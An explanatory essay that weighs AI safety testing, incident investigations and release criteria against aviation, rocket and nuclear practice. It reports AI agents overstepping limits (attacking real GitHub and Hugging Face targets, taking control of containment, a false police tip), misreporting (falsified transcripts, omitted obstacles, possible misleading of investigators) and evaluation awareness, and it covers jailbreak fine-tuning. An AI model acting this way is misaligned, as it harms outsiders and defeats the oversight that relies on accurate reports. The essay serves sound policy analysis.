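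In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari summarises further findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. Anthropic replayed the most serious run several times from one point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83 per cent of these replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Every replay started from a situation that Mythos 5 had created and that had already led to an attack once, so these percentages are not failure rates for the whole exercise. They do show that the original attack was not a fluke for this model.

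AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even when it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model frequently reasoned that they were simulated anyway, so a clearer label on the test environment would not have been enough to stop it.

### Containing a test

Norm 6 requires that a failure during a test harm nobody outside the test. Rocket engineers expect some test flights to fail, so they protect the public in ways that do not depend on the rocket working. Before a launch from an American range, safety staff calculate where debris could fall and set limits that the rocket must not cross. If it crosses them, a flight termination system separate from the rocket's guidance destroys it, triggered either automatically or by a safety officer who does not work for the launch team. US rules limit expected public casualties to one per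 10,000 launches.

Range safety systems can also fail. On the first test flight of SpaceX's complete Starship rocket, in April 2023, the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up after the destruct charges fired. Because the range also uses other safeguards, the vehicle was over the sea and nobody was hurt.

The 2026 tests had no equally independent safeguard. OpenAI's agents gained control of parts of the system meant to contain them. Anthropic and Irregular each assumed that the test environment was cut off from the internet, and real-time monitoring could have shown that it was not. AISI's agents had an open internet connection, so they did not need to break out. AISI's general security monitoring detected them only after they had approached real people.

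The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 also happened during a test. Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. The operators switched off the emergency cooling system so that it would not interfere, and blocked some of the automatic shutdown signals. The planners had treated the exercise as a test of electrical equipment and had not properly involved specialists in reactor safety. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, a design flaw in the control rods briefly raised the power. Engineers at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had observed this effect in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it.

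The AI companies likewise turned off safeguards that would have interfered with a measurement, and OpenAI's early warnings did not reach the managers who needed them. The harm in 2026 was tiny by comparison, but the missing safeguards mattered more to the outcome. The emergency cooling system would probably not have prevented the explosion, whereas Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked its models' attacks, and OpenAI says its review system would have flagged many of its agents' actions.

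Testers who want to measure the model alone have to switch off its filters, and the containment then has to make up for their absence. The containment also has to work against a model whose abilities the testers do not yet know, since the purpose of the test is to discover them.

### How independent were the investigations?

In August 1986, Soviet officials told an international meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by violating rules. An international advisory group largely accepted this account but revised its view in 1992, after learning more about the reactor's design.

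Aviation has rules intended to prevent this problem. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, an independent authority investigates a serious accident to prevent others, not to assign blame. It has unrestricted access to the wreckage and the flight recorders, and it publishes a final report, within 12 months if possible. The manufacturer helps because it knows the aircraft best. Investigators may keep sensitive material such as cockpit recordings private, but the manufacturer does not decide what they publish.

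| | Air accident | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main investigator | Independent authority | OpenAI, with outside advisers | Anthropic, with Irregular | AISI |
| Outside review | Part of the system | METR and Redwood, on seven agreed questions | METR review planned in July | METR review planned in August |
| Control over publication | The authority | OpenAI, including the right to remove non-public details from METR's report | Anthropic | AISI |

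The METR and Redwood team took no fee, though it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the team could examine. The agreed questions excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. The team therefore could not investigate why the staff on call had let the June run continue. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

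OpenAI first offered the team two days on site and a selection of about 285 transcripts, but the team got six days and about 1,300 transcripts. To check whether this collection was complete, the researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

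The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in six days, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them. That model had taken part in the attack. METR caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The evidence was also less secure than a flight recorder, which a crew cannot rewrite. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in what looked like small experiments. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but readers with only OpenAI's report would have had no reason to ask which records it meant.

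OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, less than six weeks after OpenAI discovered its agents' role. Air accident investigations usually take much longer. METR has proposed broader investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and judge whether a developer's fixes are likely to work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that such investigations could take weeks or months.

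A company's control over publication can affect what investigators report, even when the investigation goes well. In November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on what it called unprecedented access to internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

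The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article based on a Bloomberg report, describes more cases that came to light in October. Claude Haiku 4.5 had used a police website to send a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier ones. The US government then told AI companies to notify those affected and deal with such incidents. Companies must detect an incident before they can notify anyone, and in April neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models attacked had detected the attacks.

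## How test results decide a release

An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority certifies the design. The authority publishes its requirements before the tests, and they include a margin, such as the factor of 1.5 for wings. The manufacturer runs the tests, but the authority decides whether the results are good enough. If the manufacturer later changes the design, it has to show that the old evidence still applies or produce new evidence. Developers of language models mostly set their own criteria and judge their own results, although some laws and agreements now involve outsiders.

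### Capability thresholds

Developers' best-known release criteria concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm and needs such safeguards during development too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, but the company still used these two levels in November.

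A wing passes its strength test if it holds 1.5 times limit load. Reaching the High capability threshold doesn't mean a language model has failed, but its developer must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. The developer itself judges whether they are sufficient.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Until February 2026 it included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. That pledge was typical of early policies, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development and deployment in all three that it compared. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Aviation authorities, by contrast, don't relax their requirements for wing strength because of competition between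 manufacturers. Anthropic reasons that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead.

### When tests cannot rule out a level

Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a capability level before they know a model has reached it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By December 2025, OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a High risk.

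On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitored all of Astra's tool use and kept many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to more secure environments. The monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

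This caution worked partly like a safety margin. For 25 days, OpenAI treated Astra as more dangerous than the evidence had yet shown, and the assumption proved correct. EASA's extra factor of 1.15 for some parts also accounts for uncertainty, but anyone can check that number. OpenAI didn't state in its announcements how far Astra's test results were from the Critical level.

A developer could express this distance as a number. Suppose a model counts as Critical if it solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and better testing later raised earlier models' first scores by as many as 12 tasks. The developer would then apply the Critical safeguards to any model that first scores 38 or higher.

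Even so, applying safeguards early would allow only for error in the estimate of the model's abilities. It wouldn't strengthen safeguards that are too weak. This precaution also starts only when somebody suspects that a model is close to a capability level. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level.

OpenAI has since proposed capability limits for all developers, who would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the main measure, combined with other evaluations. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and lower values are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from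 step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. If another laboratory's tokens were twice as long, an equally good model would have a perplexity of 8 × 8 = 64 on the same text. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used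 external tools when that was unsafe. It had also become more persistent on difficult tasks, and Mint describes a trade-off between this and staying within limits.

The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify them. None of these three accounts gives the scores, the number of trials or the pass mark, or states whether OpenAI had set it beforehand. Readers learn what kind of behaviour fell short but not by how much, as they would if Airbus had reported that the A380's wing broke early without giving the load.

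OpenAI may have judged GPT-6 Astra partly against the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. If every model had to match the last one, the standard would rise or fall with the previous model's results. A successor to GPT-6 Astra that went beyond its target 2 per cent of the time would fail, even though it did far better than Sol, which OpenAI had released.

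The decision is still good evidence that internal tests can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away and announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. Without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell whether the new model was better than the shelved one or OpenAI lowered its standard for release.

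GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The argument is plausible for tests of deception, but the scores alone can't show how much evaluation awareness affected them.

### What a safety case contains

A system card reports many results, and readers have to work out whether together they justify a release. In a safety case, the developer has to argue explicitly that the results justify a release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to justify both developing and deploying a system.

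Suppose the appliance shop wants its chatbot to approve refunds of up to $50. Before any tests, the manager decides how much fraud the shop can tolerate. A short safety case might look like this:

- Claim: Over the next three months, false refunds through the chatbot will cost the shop less than $2,000 a month.
- Argument: The chatbot rarely approves a refund that the shop does not owe. If someone finds a way to make it do so, separate software stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $1,500, and staff investigate before restarting them.
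- Evidence: Five testers who knew the design spent 40 hours each trying to get false refunds, and their best method worked in 3 of 100 attempts. The software stopped refunds at the limit in every one of 200 simulated days. In a rehearsal, staff found the false refunds that a colleague had planted.
- Doubts: Criminals may be more skilled than the testers, or may stay below the daily limit.

A criminal who tried the testers' best method once from each of 200 accounts would expect to get 200 × 0.03 × $50 = $300. A method that always worked would bring in $10,000 without the daily limit and at most $1,500 with it. The red team can't rule out such a method, so the claim depends mainly on the limit.

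The second doubt is more serious, because a criminal who took $100 a day for 30 days would get $3,000 without reaching the limit. So the shop can't accept the claim yet. It could have staff check a sample of refunds every day, but it would then need evidence that these checks catch small frauds. If the shop had reported only the red team's 3 per cent, nobody would have noticed this gap.

### Safety cases for training, and their critics

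On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines on how developers should train their most advanced models. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

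The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's training guidelines, which do not cover deployment. Under these guidelines, developers should repeatedly red-team the test environment with versions of the model saved during training, keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and stop training if evaluation awareness exceeds a set limit. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, adds that several senior managers should review the safety case, each with a veto, and that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

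The vetoes would make it harder for one manager to push a run through, but the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its parent foundation's board oversees them.

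Specialists in older fields are wary of how AI developers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the foundations of AI safety cases need rethinking. Experience with aircraft supports some of this caution. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the years before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long record was safe. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

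Leveson has similarly warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A developer could reduce this problem by paying a separate team to write the section on doubts. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases".

A safety case for a language model is only as good as the tests it cites, and it can leave out possible causes of harm, as the sketch Mylius examined did.

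### Checks from outside

*AI Red Teaming*, by CISA's Spring and Bawa, defines red-teaming as third-party evaluation. By that definition, the internal tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were not red-teaming. Developers also make most release decisions internally. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of developers' 2025 plans, lists internal councils and advisory groups, company boards, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, but neither organisation has a regulator's power to refuse a certificate.

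Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes such risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. The article doesn't specify how long testers should attack a model or what result is acceptable.

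The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, goes further by requiring them to define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. The criteria must include a safety margin for uncertainty, for example in case the tests did not bring out a model's full abilities. Signatories must also normally use independent evaluators. This is close to the engineering sequence, except that each developer chooses its own criteria and margin. OpenAI (2026) has published a document on how its practices match the code and a California law on AI transparency.

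Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires audits. An audit against a developer's own framework can show that the company kept its promises, but not that they were strict enough. The White House accord of September 2026 also includes an external auditor, but the Associated Press describes the accord as a form of self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could see unpublished results, but they would need further powers to stop a release.

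Standards bodies and volunteers have written guidance too. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual sets out eight phases, from planning to repair, and calls for findings that other testers can reproduce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. Organisations can be certified under ISO 42001, but the certificate covers how they manage AI, not how well a model resists attack. In 2025, ISO was also preparing a document specifically on red-teaming. CSET wants NIST or a similar body to collect and publish best practices, because participants at CSET's workshop in December 2024 agreed that none existed.

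| Check | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Adversarial testing and a record of it |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Acceptance criteria and a margin that the developer chooses, and normally outside evaluators |
| Illinois law | Binding | Audits |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Outsiders who work inside the company |
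| OWASP manual | Voluntary | A method for testing |
| ISO 42001 | Voluntary | A system for managing AI |

None of these checks sets a maximum failure rate for every model or a minimum number of hours that every model must withstand attack. Only the EU code requires something like a pass mark, and it lets each developer set its own.

### Testing again after a change

Developers of language models reuse evidence from earlier versions, much as aircraft makers do for a close derivative of a tested design. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported on GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Reusing evidence is reasonable if the new model behaves like the old one, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on safety, so developers can't assume similar behavior just because two models are closely related.

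A small amount of extra training can undo a model's safety training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to weaken its safeguards, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. A developer therefore can't assume an update is safe just because it wasn't meant to affect safety.

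How much evidence carries over depends on what has changed.

| Change | What may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Developer patches a filter | Tests of the model without the filter | Attacks on the whole product, and false alarms on harmless requests |
| Developer retrains the model | Tests of separate software, such as the shop's refund limit | The model, and the filter's performance on its new answers |
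| Developer connects a new tool | Tests of conversations that don't use the tool | Prompt injection through the tool, and actions the model can take with it |

Suppose a model gave no harmful answers to 3,000 independent test requests before an update and gives none to 300 after it. By the rule of three, the new results alone give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. Pooling all 3,300 results would lower the bound to about 0.09 per cent, but this is valid only if the update did not change the failure rate. A tester could instead count each old result as a tenth of a new one, which gives the equivalent of 600 new results and a bound of 0.5 per cent. The tester would need to justify the choice of a tenth, perhaps with records of how often earlier updates changed the results.

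Fixing a model can make earlier test results out of date. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks and, according to the system card that thezvi quotes, adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Jailbreak results from before the adjustment don't describe the released models. Testers also need to check whether the models now refuse more harmless requests, as the retrained detector WARD did.

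Some rules set out when a developer must reassess a model. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power on certain tests, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that EU rules require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk. The requirement to revise after such changes matters more than the six-month review, because a developer may update a model several times in six months.

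### Fixed standards now, or later?

Spring and Bawa argue that AI developers should use established software testing methods now. They answer three common claims that AI is too different for these methods. Ordinary software can also kill people. In the 1980s, faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to several deaths. Ordinary software also has to cope with unexpected conditions, as a car's automatic brakes must on a slippery road. And it can behave unpredictably. The fault in the Therac-25 was hard to reproduce because it depended on the order in which operations happened to run.

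These are good reasons to keep records, state test conditions and repeat tests after a change. They are weaker reasons to adopt a particular pass mark, because a general chatbot has no specification as clear as the one for a car's brakes.

OpenAI also wants rules soon. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national requirements and prefers meaningful action to "policy perfection". Without common rules, a developer that holds back a model out of caution is at a disadvantage to competitors that continue releasing theirs.

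CSET found that methods of evaluation had not kept pace with AI. Replacing a test named in law may take years, so the law could preserve mistakes that researchers have already found. Suppose a government had required models in 2023 to refuse at least 99 per cent of the 520 requests in AdvBench, as judged by a search for refusal phrases. Developers could have passed by training on the list, and the search would have counted some useless answers as failures to refuse. A model that passed could still have been easy to break with a new attack.

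A law could avoid much of this by setting the test procedure and leaving a body to choose and update the attacks. Developers would have to write down the pass mark before the tests, report how many attempts and hours the attackers had, and test again after every significant change. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to publish the two scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits it had set for them.
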